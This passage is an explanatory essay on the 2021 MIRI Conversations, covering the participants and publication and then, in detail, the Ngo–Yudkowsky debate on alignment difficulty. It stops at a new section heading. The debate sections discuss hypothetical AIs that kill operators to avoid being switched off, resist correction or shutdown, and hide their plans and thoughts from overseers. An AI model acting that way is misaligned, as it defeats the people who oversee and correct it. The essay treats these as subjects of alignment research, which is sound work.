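# The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations as a Model of Transcribed Alignment Reasoning

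## What the conversations were and how they were published

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about artificial intelligence held in chatrooms between September and November 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted them. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, and it studies the dangers of very capable AI. Its researchers argued with people from other organisations, several of them much less pessimistic, about how hard it will be to make such systems do what their makers intend and how fast AI will advance. MIRI then published the logs almost unedited on its own blog and on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, three web forums that people in the field read.

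### The speakers and what divided them

Yudkowsky appears in all twelve logs. His colleagues Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and Rob Bensinger, who later edited the text, also appear. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists the other main speakers' employers. Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy (a foundation that funds much of the field's work), Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah at the AI company DeepMind. Richard Ngo had joined OpenAI by the time the logs came out. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, appears more briefly, as do Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and the researcher Beth Barnes.

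Yudkowsky came to the talks convinced that the alignment problem was extremely hard, that the field had made almost no progress on it, and that he had no promising ideas for changing that. According to MIRI's index page for the series, he also expected human-level AI to take the world by surprise and very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy it. Ngo was unsure how hard the problem would be and was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the work on it. Christiano thought that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, were already essentially the technology for human-level AI, and that developers would scale it up over the coming decades with gradual and predictable effects.

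### The vocabulary

The speakers share a set of terms that they seldom explain. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot for every scrap of dirt it picks up, and the robot learns to tip its bin out on the floor and start again. The robot is misaligned because it has become very good at something nobody wanted. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can. A system that could take up accountancy one week and molecular biology the next, at the level of a trained person, would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it plays. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful AI. In a gradual takeoff, AI systems might take over a little more of the world's drug design each year. In a fast one, a single laboratory's system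 might go from a curiosity to out-inventing every drug company on Earth within weeks.

A *pivotal act* is an action, done with an early AGI, that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. The standard example comes from the opening log, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky described building self-replicating machines of molecular size and using them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He was not proposing this. He said he had a different act in mind, which was easier to align but just as politically unacceptable, and that he used melting GPUs as a stand-in because it conveyed about the right level of power.

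The term *crux* comes from the habits of argument around LessWrong. A person's crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change their view on the question in dispute. Suppose Anna wants her town to build a second bridge only because she expects traffic to double. The traffic forecast is her crux. If Ben opposes the bridge only because he expects traffic to stay flat, the forecast is a crux for him too, and they have found a *double crux*. They can stop arguing about the bridge and look at traffic figures instead. The method of searching for such a shared belief is also called double crux.

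Ngo started looking for cruxes early. Fifteen minutes into the first conversation, he suggested using an AI to speed up alignment research, and Yudkowsky replied that this would already require an extreme degree of alignment. Ngo wrote that this seemed to be a crux for him. Some minutes later, he suggested that people might build AIs much more intelligent than humans but much less inclined to pursue goals, and asked Yudkowsky, "Is this a crux for you?" Yudkowsky wrote several paragraphs in reply without answering yes or no, but he said he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if he turned out to be wrong about the kind of search that hard problems require.

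### How the talks worked

The participants typed their conversations in several channels that MIRI had created for the purpose on the chat service Discord. Soares moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which began on 5 September 2021 at eleven o'clock, according to the log's timestamps. The two men agreed at the start to take a break after about ninety minutes, and Yudkowsky was willing to continue afterwards if Ngo was still awake enough. Ngo and Soares also kept running summaries in Google Docs, where others could reply.

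Typing suits an argument like this because a speaker can take five minutes to answer with the exact words of the question still on the screen. But messages can also cross. On that first morning, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and a minute later Yudkowsky posted more of his reply to the previous question.

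Other researchers read along and commented, some of them in the chat. Tallinn sent his comments as a Google Doc on 18 September, four days after Ngo and Yudkowsky's second round. A week later, Ngo set out his own beliefs in a prepared document, which appears in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, explaining that he had spent much of the debate probing Yudkowsky's. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), also includes emails. MIRI used coloured text to distinguish the live exchange between the two main speakers from other people's chat and from material written at leisure.

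On 6 November, just before publication, Yudkowsky added two notes at the head of the opening log. In one, he wrote that he had come with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck and things he wanted to say about them, while Ngo had come with questions. When he reread the log, he thought this made him look evasive. He called it a minor hiccup in an experimental format and thought the conversation would have gone better if both had begun by stating their positions, or if he had kept to answering Ngo's questions. The other note asked readers not to summarise the dialogue as if it had one main point.

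### What MIRI changed and what it left alone

Bensinger writes in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, the LessWrong page that collects the logs, that he edited and posted the series and that Matthew Graves did much of the formatting. MIRI stated the editing rule at the top of the opening log. The editors fixed typos and "a handful of confusingly-worded sentences", and added paragraph breaks, links and the figures the speakers referred to. They redacted nothing of substance, apart from the names of people who preferred not to be cited. They joined some logs where a conversation had moved from one channel to another. They also swapped the order of some messages to make the exchange easier to follow, and marked each swap with an extra timestamp. For example, where the messages about mathematics crossed, the published text puts Yudkowsky's posts of 11:27 and 11:33 together, before the question Ngo posted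 at 11:32.

MIRI chose to edit the conversations lightly by the standards of published debate. It explains on its index page that it wanted to offer "a relatively unfiltered snapshot" of some debates about alignment. MIRI could achieve this modest aim without helping any reader reason better, so judging the logs as a model of reasoning asks more of them than MIRI promised. The light editing does help for that purpose, because the editors kept false starts and misunderstandings that a polished version would have hidden, and a reader can see where an argument went wrong and how long the speakers took to notice.

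### Order, dates and length

MIRI sorts the logs into three parts. Ngo and Yudkowsky are the main speakers in the first, Christiano and Yudkowsky are the main speakers in the second, and the third has a mix of speakers. The conversation dates in the table below come from MIRI's index page. The November posting dates come from the listings of GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of LessWrong, and the posting dates for the last three logs come from Barnett's (2025) episode notes for the podcast edition, *2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI (2021) posted the Shulman log on its blog on 4 December. Where only a latest possible date is available, it comes from MIRI's newsletters.

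| Log | Talks held (2021) | Posted |
|---|---|---|
| **Part One** | | |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | 5–12 September | 15 November 2021 |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | 14 September | 18 November 2021 |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | 14–15 September | 22 November 2021 |
| Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | 18–20 September | by 31 December 2021 |
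| **Part Two** | | |
| Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 20–21 September | 25 November 2021 |
| Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 21–22 September | 4 December 2021 |
| More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 22–24 September | by 31 December 2021 |
| Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | 23 September – 2 October | by 31 December 2021 |
| **Part Three** | | |
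| Ngo's view on alignment difficulty | 25 September | by 28 February 2022 |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | 4 October | 21 February 2022 |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | 19 October – 27 November | 23 February 2022 |
| Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | 6–14 November | 28 February 2022 |

Ten of the twelve logs began within a month, and Yudkowsky was often in two debates at once. For example, on 14 September he finished a round with Ngo and started discussing Christiano's view of takeoff. The first logs appeared about ten weeks after the talks, and the October exchange with Ngo appeared more than four months after it took place. When Christiano and Yudkowsky stopped on 27 November, four of the earlier logs were already on LessWrong, open to comment.

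Part Two also includes two essays. One is a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks attempts, including Cotra's, to forecast AGI from comparisons with biology. The other is Karnofsky's reply, dated 23 December. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) mentions both, along with the eight logs then available. MIRI announced the end of the series the following spring, the day after the Shah log was posted. Readers could then raise anything about the series in an open thread on LessWrong, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah had offered to answer questions there, mainly on Wednesday 2 March 2022. The announcement, *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), stressed that they were taking part in a personal capacity. For people without a LessWrong account, the organisers copied questions over from the Effective Altruism Forum.

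One reader in the thread *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* cited LessWrong's count of 198,846 words, called it "a decent-sized novel", and asked whether anyone planned to invest in summaries. The opening log has an estimated reading time of 99 minutes. GreaterWrong (2021) lists 60 minutes for the first Christiano log and 66 for the one with Cotra.

MIRI's index page had linked to recordings of most of the posts, but Peter Barnett, a MIRI employee who prefers listening to reading, did not think a good audio version existed. In September 2025 he released one as a podcast, using AI-generated speech with a different voice for each participant so that listeners could tell who was talking. *AI generated podcast of the 2021 MIRI Conversations* explains that he made it in his own time and not for MIRI. The last three logs last five hours in this edition, including two hours and 46 minutes for the conversation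 between Shah and Yudkowsky.

### Earlier exchanges

MIRI presented two other texts as useful context for the series. One of these, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, is a chat from early September 2021 that MIRI (2021) put on its blog on 11 November, four days before the first log. It resembles the series in form, but all the participants other than Yudkowsky are anonymous by default, and MIRI itself could not tell which invitee had typed what. Yudkowsky hoped that anonymity would bring out their real thoughts. However, it prevents readers from following one person's view from one remark to the next, as they can with Ngo or Christiano in the series.

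The other text is *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, in which Soares responds to a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, with Carlsmith's answers inline. Carlsmith had put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5% or more. Soares agreed that it was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. MIRI recommended the comments as a good distillation of its leaders' views, and they present that side in a more orderly way than anything Yudkowsky wrote on 5 September. An earlier version of MIRI's index page also listed older background reading. Yudkowsky wrote all of it except *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which gives some idea of how much of Yudkowsky's thinking readers of the logs were expected to know already.

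Yudkowsky had argued in public at this length once before. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a generally intelligent AI would be able to improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". They published the debate as a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by James Miller and by Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 conversations. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again, live, in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). In 2013, MIRI collected the material in a free ebook, which was 730 pages long according to the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013).

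That earlier debate was slower and tidier, with Hanson and Yudkowsky each finishing an essay before the other replied. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* contains corrected versions of their posts with extra citations, and a summary of the whole dispute by Kaj Sotala. In 2021 MIRI published its logs with far less preparation. About half an hour into his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky brought up Hanson and said that GPT-3 had turned out simpler in design and more general in ability than even he had argued for in 2008.

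## The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty

When the debate began on 5 September, Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that humans would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs, but he doubted that they would have to do it without help from AIs. He thought the evidence of the past decade pointed towards an easier problem. Yudkowsky explained that people who think alignment is easy often have a procedure in mind and have overlooked how hard one of its steps is, so he tended to look for that step. Ngo had no particular procedure in mind, and for long stretches each man waited for the other to say something definite enough to test.

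### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky started from a prediction that, even if politics went well, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world once somebody turned up its intelligence. He concluded that one of the early groups would have to use its AGI for a pivotal act before then. The act would have to be big, he reasoned, because if unaided humans could do it, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act.

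A task that hard requires search. The world is complicated, so reaching even a simple goal can take a long, intricate series of actions, and something has to pick out the few that lead there from all the possible actions. Yudkowsky called this selection of actions by their outcomes *consequentialism*, using the word to describe how a mind works rather than the ethical theory of the same name. As evidence, he noted that the same person will get food in quite different environments, so something in the person must be steering towards food.

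Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the strength of the search, whatever task people set it. His stock example is a machine that makes paperclips. Killing the people who might switch the machine off would lead to more paperclips, so a good enough search for ways to make them will find that plan. To remove any suggestion of malice, he asked Ngo on 8 September to imagine a time machine that outputs whatever actions will result in more paperclips. He thinks such a machine would be deadlier than any mind, even though it has no thoughts or desires.

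Ngo asked where consequentialism is located in a simpler creature, and suggested that in a cat most of it lies between the visual cortex, which recognises the mouse, and the motor cortex, which moves the limbs. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that when a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments happen all over its brain. The adjusted parts later react in ways that help the cat catch mice, even if none of them is searching for anything at that moment. Humans learn this way too, but they also search deliberately through imagined plans, which he gave as part of the reason that humans have spaceships and cats do not. Evolution produced both abilities without imagining anything. Yudkowsky's concept of consequentialism covers all of these cases, which makes it widely applicable but also makes it hard to say what it would exclude.

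The argument's weakest premise is its first, that the world needs one dramatic act to get through the arrival of AGI. If that is false, the world may never need the dangerous kind of search. Ngo remarked on the first day that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default", then agreed to work within it so that they could keep to one subject. On 8 September he offered two milder acts. AI could help monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together without fear of a secret race, or it could produce demonstrations of the danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky answered that governments would not agree to strict enough monitoring, and that an AI able to persuade leaders on demand would be practising superhuman manipulation, about the worst ability to try to align. Ngo did not pursue the point, because he thought he had more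 to offer on cognition than on geopolitics and was wary of making political claims in public. They therefore spent only a few minutes of the first two sessions on the premise the argument most depends on.

### Ngo's replies

Ngo thought that understanding the world could be separated from pursuing goals in it. By agency he meant, roughly, large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods, and he gave two historical reasons why humans have so much of it. Our ancestors had to act constantly to survive. Genes also do not pass on what parents have learned, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch, which makes humans good at unfamiliar tasks. Yudkowsky nodded along to the first point and called the second indisputable. Training a neural network on text or mathematics applies neither pressure, so Ngo expected such networks to end up less agentic than a human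 of equal ability. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

Ngo drew a more general claim from this, that a trait training does not reward may never appear. Suppose people train an AI on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason powerfully over that span and still forget what it was doing if they ran it for a month, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. An AI might lack self-awareness for the same reason. Yudkowsky replied that limiting an AI's attention span was already on his list of ways to reduce the danger, though he did not think the whole list would make an AI safe. As a counterexample, he recalled that researchers had trained the language model Transformer-XL to attend to about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time and then found that it could handle about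 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised even by a hundredfold one.

Ngo was less successful in defending obedience. He claimed that a mind could have something like "obey" as its rough goal just as naturally as "make paperclips". Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Rules that tell an agent what to do in every situation have to account for every detail of the world, whereas an agent with a goal can look at its situation and work out what to do. Ngo agreed and said that his claim had been far too general.

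Ngo's best reply came on 8 September, when he described a system that is given a situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation can be imaginary. Ngo argued that such a system reasons about consequences but isn't trying to achieve anything, unlike an agent that chooses its words for their effect on readers. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be somewhat less dangerous. But he pointed out that someone could enter the real world as the "imaginary" situation, and the same planner, unchanged, would then produce plans as dangerous as any agent's. They now agreed that the distinction between planner and agent was real but disagreed about how much safety it provided, which neither could measure.

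Ngo asked whether developers could train a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that the fraction has to be so small that the AI never finishes that thought.

### The theorem prover, turn by turn

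One thread from 5 September shows the method at its best. Shortly after half past eleven, Ngo asked about an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, which AI systems have since done. He and Yudkowsky discussed the idea on and off for about two hours.

Yudkowsky first granted that if people could save the world with an AI that only proved theorems, and did not even have to explain them to anyone, that would immediately become the obvious line of research. He added that his model of intelligence ruled out very little. Someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He worried about what people would manage to build first, and in a hurry.

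Ngo described a setup in which one AI sets problems and another solves them. Through this contest, the solver becomes far better than any human at proving theorems, without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was underestimating what the task takes. He argued that humans prove theorems with the same mental equipment they use for chipping flint handaxes and dealing with other humans, so an AI that was very good at proofs might also be good at handling people.

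Yudkowsky relied here on a distinction between *deep* and *shallow* problem-solving patterns. Shallow patterns are a vast number of memorised regularities that cover the cases a system has seen, while deep patterns are more general and carry over to tasks that look quite different. When Ngo later used the word "shallow", Yudkowsky asked what he meant and suggested testing whether the system fails on an example mildly outside its training data. A shallow system might predict the answer to 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. He immediately admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown those two tasks to be uncomfortably close. He considered GPT-3 a heap of shallow patterns and suspected that just adding more layers to such a network would not produce AGI. Ngo wrote that this helped him understand Yudkowsky's position.

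Ngo then accepted, for the sake of argument, that above a certain level of intelligence an AI needs deep patterns, and that these lead it to pursue goals in the world. He suggested that there might still be a lot of room between human intelligence and that level, and that AIs in between could help to solve alignment. Yudkowsky granted only that a shallow mind with an enormous memory might plausibly save the world if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He would not grant that helping with alignment resembled this. Ngo added that he had in mind an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do, which is a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky had conceded.

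Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to the source of their disagreement when Ngo argued that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, so an AI that matched Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one that matched him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed with the literal statement, but said Ngo would keep overestimating the difference in difficulty until he knew what the two abilities have in common. When Ngo asked what that was, Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much luck explaining it to anyone, but that people who lack the explanation should still expect to be biased in a known direction. Ngo replied that there is an opposite bias, because people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any thinking creature must both see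 and hear. Each man now had a reason to distrust the other's intuition, but they still lacked the explanation that might have settled the disagreement.

After a break they moved from theorems to science. Yudkowsky considered science much riskier and asked Ngo to predict why. Ngo guessed that humans would have to understand and judge the results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added others. An AI scientist has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it, and it may also have to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. Ngo thought all of this came in degrees, and that an AI that only read files of particle collider results would need very little of it. Yudkowsky granted that such an AI might be less dangerous than one that ran its own experiments, though still more dangerous than one that only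 did pure mathematics. But he could not think of a pivotal act it could perform, and soon afterwards he remarked that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock were enough to save the world.

Their agreement ended there. Ngo admitted that he kept proposing "alignment research" as the thing a weakened AI could do, and that he hadn't been very specific about what it involved. Yudkowsky had already said that he saw almost no resemblance between such research and proving theorems. If Ngo had named a concrete piece of alignment work, they could have asked which of the listed abilities it needed, but he ended the session by saying he should think about pivotal acts he was willing to defend. The thread is still informative, because each concession covers a specific kind of system, and together the concessions show the dispute moving from what intelligence is to what people would need it for.

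### Red cars and lasers

That day, Yudkowsky said that an AI trained to be very good at driving red cars would also have the basic ability to drive blue ones, even if it were trained to refuse. He used the comparison again when Ngo argued that an AI scientist need not think about itself, saying that an AI with experience of only red cars would need just a small nudge to start driving blue ones. On 8 September he added that one could in principle build a driver that is helpless in a blue car, but that the first one training produces will not be like that.

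The comparison makes Yudkowsky's claim very clear but gives no reason to believe it, since everyone already knows that paint doesn't affect driving. Ngo was asking whether proving theorems and seizing power differ as little as red and blue cars do, or as much as a car and a boat. Yudkowsky's evidence came from humans, who design cars despite having a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". Evolution rewarded our ancestors for making neat handaxes and outwitting each other, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power plants. These are real cases of abilities carrying over to new tasks, but both concern the one species that, as Ngo had pointed out, must relearn everything in each generation. When Ngo repeated this point on 8 September, Yudkowsky did not follow him ("Huh???"). Soares had to supply the missing words, and Ngo moved on.

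At the end of the 8 September session, Yudkowsky was trying to explain *coherence*, the property of a mind whose parts do not work against each other. Suppose someone pays five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the two oranges for four apples. They have lost an apple for nothing. Training that removes such waste pushes a mind towards behaving as if it were maximising *expected utility*. A mind that does this gives each outcome a value, multiplies the value by the outcome's probability, and prefers the plan with the highest total. An even chance of something worth 10 scores 5, so it beats a guaranteed 4. Several theorems show that, under various assumptions, an agent must choose this way if it is never to lose out as the apple trader did. Yudkowsky compared the parts of a coherent mind to photons in a laser, which all point the same way although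 nothing forces each one into line.

In notes dated 12 September, Soares turned the image of the beam into an argument. He argued that a plan that can push history into a narrow band must keep correcting itself, as a beam would have to refocus through fog or redirect after hitting a mirror. Shutting an AI down scatters the beam as fog does, and changing its goals deflects it as a mirror does. People want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they put there themselves. *Corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down, therefore conflicts with the property that makes the plan work. Soares also stressed that none of the mathematics determines the beam's direction. Yudkowsky, who had repeatedly objected to summaries that week, replied "GOOD ANALOGY."

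The light-beam analogy explains more than the car analogy because it gives a mechanism, which a doubtful reader can challenge. A beam of light cannot distinguish fog from a human hand, but a planner sophisticated enough to steer history presumably could, so the difficulty must lie in getting it to treat them differently. As evidence of this difficulty, Yudkowsky said that people at a workshop had spent several days inventing systems that would let their operators shut them down, and every proposal had failed. Lukas Gloor, who read the published logs, thought that humans were evidence for the opposite view. Some people care more about helping or respecting someone than about any goal of their own, which made him wonder whether corrigibility might be a fairly natural trait.

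Soares himself identified the other gap, guessing that Ngo might accept everything about lasers and conclude that it would be better to save the world without them. In that case, the two sides disagreed about whether systems that memorise "zillions of shallow patterns" could do enough. Soares thought such systems would neither kill nor save anyone, and he put almost none of his effort into aligning them. He suspected that Ngo thought roughly the reverse and asked him to confirm or correct this.

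### The turn to the meta level

On 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a criticism Ngo had made at the end of the previous session. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was trusting one powerful abstraction, consequentialism, too much, as he had done with recursive self-improvement in his 2008 debate with Hanson. In that debate Yudkowsky had put great weight on an AI repeatedly upgrading its own intelligence, but AI had since become far more capable without this.

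Yudkowsky thought his mistake was different. He had made a correct argument about the wrong subject, like a company founder who worries about serving a million users and then fails because he cannot hire programmers. Ngo replied that the argument had contained a hidden premise, that nothing else would come along and make the abstraction less relevant, and that the argument was incorrect once that premise was included. Yudkowsky wrote "Sure," and added that one should learn to state such premises out loud. Few disagreements in the logs are resolved this clearly. Within sixteen minutes of first describing the mistake, Yudkowsky had accepted a precise version of Ngo's criticism.

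A few minutes later they found that they had been using "miracle" differently. Ngo took it to mean an event of negligible probability, while Yudkowsky meant any welcome surprise that his model did not predict, and wanted people to prepare for one. Ngo searched the transcript for the earlier remark and saw that he had misread it. He asked for a probability that such a surprise would save the world. Yudkowsky would say only that it was less than 10%, mostly because humanity was badly placed to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was much less confident about how far they disagreed on AI cognition.

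After the break, Ngo asked whether expected utility theory had made any successful predictions. He expected a quick answer, but the topic took up most of the next hour. Yudkowsky said that a deep theory rarely gets credit for its predictions because common sense already predicts the same things. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, which everyone already knew. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and act on the combination. Ngo wanted a prediction that had been in doubt before it was tested. He said that clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have, and that testing predictions made in advance is about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky answered that with only two major examples of general intelligence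 to learn from, evolution and humans, one has to reason from known facts as carefully as possible. He said the alternative was to profess humility while relying on some other theory without saying so.

Ngo and Yudkowsky each had a fair point, but neither could use the other's. Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction from the notion of probability, and Ngo offered most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, which he considered too easy. He compared himself to a man lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north without first apologising for having no map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than that, so the weaknesses of the theory that implied they were lost mattered.

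The most useful part of this dispute took place in writing, under the log, after MIRI published it in November. Yudkowsky told Ngo there that he was putting probability theory and Newtonian gravity "into the same bucket". Newton's theory is a claim about how the world happens to be, and it earned trust when astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is a tool for organising what one knows, closer to arithmetic. Before using calculus on the planets, one should ask how we know that they move in the way this piece of calculus describes, rather than whether calculus has produced impressive discoveries.

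Ngo accepted the contrast but raised a more basic question: "Does the abstraction even make sense?" Many ideas that aim to unify everything are too vague to be wrong. Someone could claim, for example, that fluid dynamics explains the economy because money flows and markets can be turbulent. A more serious example is cultural evolution, which describes something real, but calling it evolution may be more of an evocative metaphor than a truth that will hold in strange new circumstances. When Yudkowsky told Ngo that consequentialism predicted something, Ngo was in much the same position as if the financier George Soros had told him that the theory of reflexivity predicted it, because he could not inspect the concept in Yudkowsky's head. Impressive advance predictions would at least show that the concept was precise enough to generate them.

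This is a better question than the one Ngo had asked on 14 September, because Yudkowsky's answer does not resolve it. A tool for organising knowledge has to be definite enough for two people to apply it and get the same result, even if it need not yield a prediction as striking as the existence of Neptune. In the same comments John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into B and also B back into A, and running both reactions at once wastes energy. Generalising from this with utility theory, Wentworth predicted that it should be possible to assign a value to every chemical in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If biologists found an exception, he expected it to have some overlooked purpose, and if they looked and found none, he said, that would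 count heavily against the theory. He knew of no experiments on the point, so the prediction was not yet a confirmed success. Ngo still called it very useful and thought that gathering more such examples was among the most promising ways to close the gap.

### Soares as moderator

Soares moderated lightly. In the first session he kept time and suggested what the crux might be, and at the end he joked that the two men were doing all his jobs for him. On 8 September Yudkowsky spent half an hour explaining why he could not convey consequentialism. He thought people needed homework exercises and that he had not worked out which ones to set. Soares proposed that they note the problem, return to the subject itself and flag the difficulty whenever it came up again. Both agreed, and the discussion of cats and planners followed. Later that day Soares raised an objection on behalf of readers, that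 a system that describes a plan differs from one that carries it out. Ngo said this was one of the points he had been trying to make.

Soares had less success on 14 September. When the argument about predictions began to go in circles, he suggested a five-minute break, after which Ngo and Yudkowsky would paraphrase each other. Yudkowsky said he would find Ngo's side painful to type out, and they dropped the subject. Soon afterwards, while discussing how governments had handled Covid-19, Ngo suggested that one could also conclude that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid a small risk. Yudkowsky replied that this was absurdly optimistic and "isn't sane". Soares warned him against attacking the person and pointed out that Ngo might not be thinking what Yudkowsky imagined. Ngo confirmed that he was not predicting this and had wanted to show that Yudkowsky was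 picking out the pessimistic readings. Yudkowsky gave his specific objection only after this clarification, saying that the American drug regulator had banned hospitals from using their own working tests while the official ones were faulty.

The discussion improved once they asked for concrete cases. Ngo asked for the least impressive thing that Yudkowsky was sure no AI would do before the end of the world. After several false starts, Yudkowsky named making two strawberries that are identical down to the cell and putting them on a plate. Soares offered a version of the disagreement that Ngo endorsed. Yudkowsky did not expect a long period in which AIs were more capable than the shallow systems of the day but still not dangerous, and much of Ngo's hope rested on that period. The remaining question was about the speed of progress. At the end of that day's discussion, Yudkowsky said he was surprised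 by how badly he had kept to concrete details after asking for them, and nominated Soares to point out such lapses in future. Soares later apologised for not having insisted on them.

### What the written notes added

Four days later, Tallinn and Soares each circulated comments, which appear in the log with Tallinn and Yudkowsky. Tallinn restated the debate in his own images to show how it was coming across to a reader. As he understood Yudkowsky, there is a "pit of generality", and an AI that gets near enough to the edge will fall in and improve catastrophically. He and Yudkowsky refined this into a slide, an edge and a fall. Tallinn said more bluntly that he had not seen much progress on the nature of cognition and had ended up more confused than before.

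Tallinn then asked Yudkowsky to describe, in a form that a programmer could build, how an AI that plots openly against its operators turns into one that hides its plotting. Ngo had not managed to do this. Yudkowsky described a progression of five kinds of system. The first only repeats what has worked before, the second can imagine new plans, and the third plans over longer periods. The fourth hides its actions because it has worked out how humans will react, and the fifth hides its thoughts from people who can read them. Tallinn matched the first four to familiar techniques, such as the tree search that game-playing programs use to look ahead, but said he would not know how to code even a toy example of the fifth. Yudkowsky agreed that this one was a lot harder to specify. In a few short comments, they had found out which parts of the story they could both express in existing technical terms.

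Soares used his notes to restate points of Ngo's that had not come across. He observed that Yudkowsky was modest about the near future and had clear reasons for his views about superintelligence, but had not explained his confidence about the period between. Yudkowsky expected the first frightening AI to arrive in that period as a distinct event, in a world much like the present one. Whenever Ngo asked about this, the discussion had shifted to the near future or to superintelligence. Soares also doubted that Yudkowsky's confidence rested mainly on the concept of consequentialism. He thought much of it came from picturing concrete scenarios and finding that every plan powerful enough to save the world looked dangerous. If he was right, the long argument about advance predictions had not tested the main basis for Yudkowsky's confidence.

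### Where the two men stood

On 14 September, Ngo said that he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not yet changed his mind much. He expected to shift somewhat after thinking them over, though probably not most of the way to Yudkowsky's position. He felt that the format was bringing diminishing returns and that he should write something longer to bring the discussion together. This led to the document of 25 September, in which he finally set out his own position. The two met again on 4 October to discuss scientific reasoning and pivotal acts.

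In the November comments, Ngo and Yudkowsky were still arguing about what kind of thing expected utility is, though on friendlier terms. Yudkowsky seconded another reader's praise for Ngo's patience and called him in many ways an innocent bystander to complaints aimed mainly at other people. Ngo thought he now understood consequentialism well enough to invent an analogy about as good as the laser analogy, but he still could not tell why Yudkowsky found the idea so much more compelling than he did. Perhaps Yudkowsky saw its details and implications better, or perhaps they had different instincts about how far to trust a high-level abstraction.

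## The debate on how fast AI will advance

Ngo hoped for a long period in which AI systems would be more capable than those of 2021 but still safe enough to help with alignment. Whether that happens depends on how fast AI advances, which Yudkowsky debated mainly with Christiano. On the afternoon of 14 September, after the day's session with Ngo, Yudkowsky began typing comments on *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay. The two then debated it live from 10:15 p.m. until after midnight. Cotra and Shulman joined them the following week.

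### What each side expected

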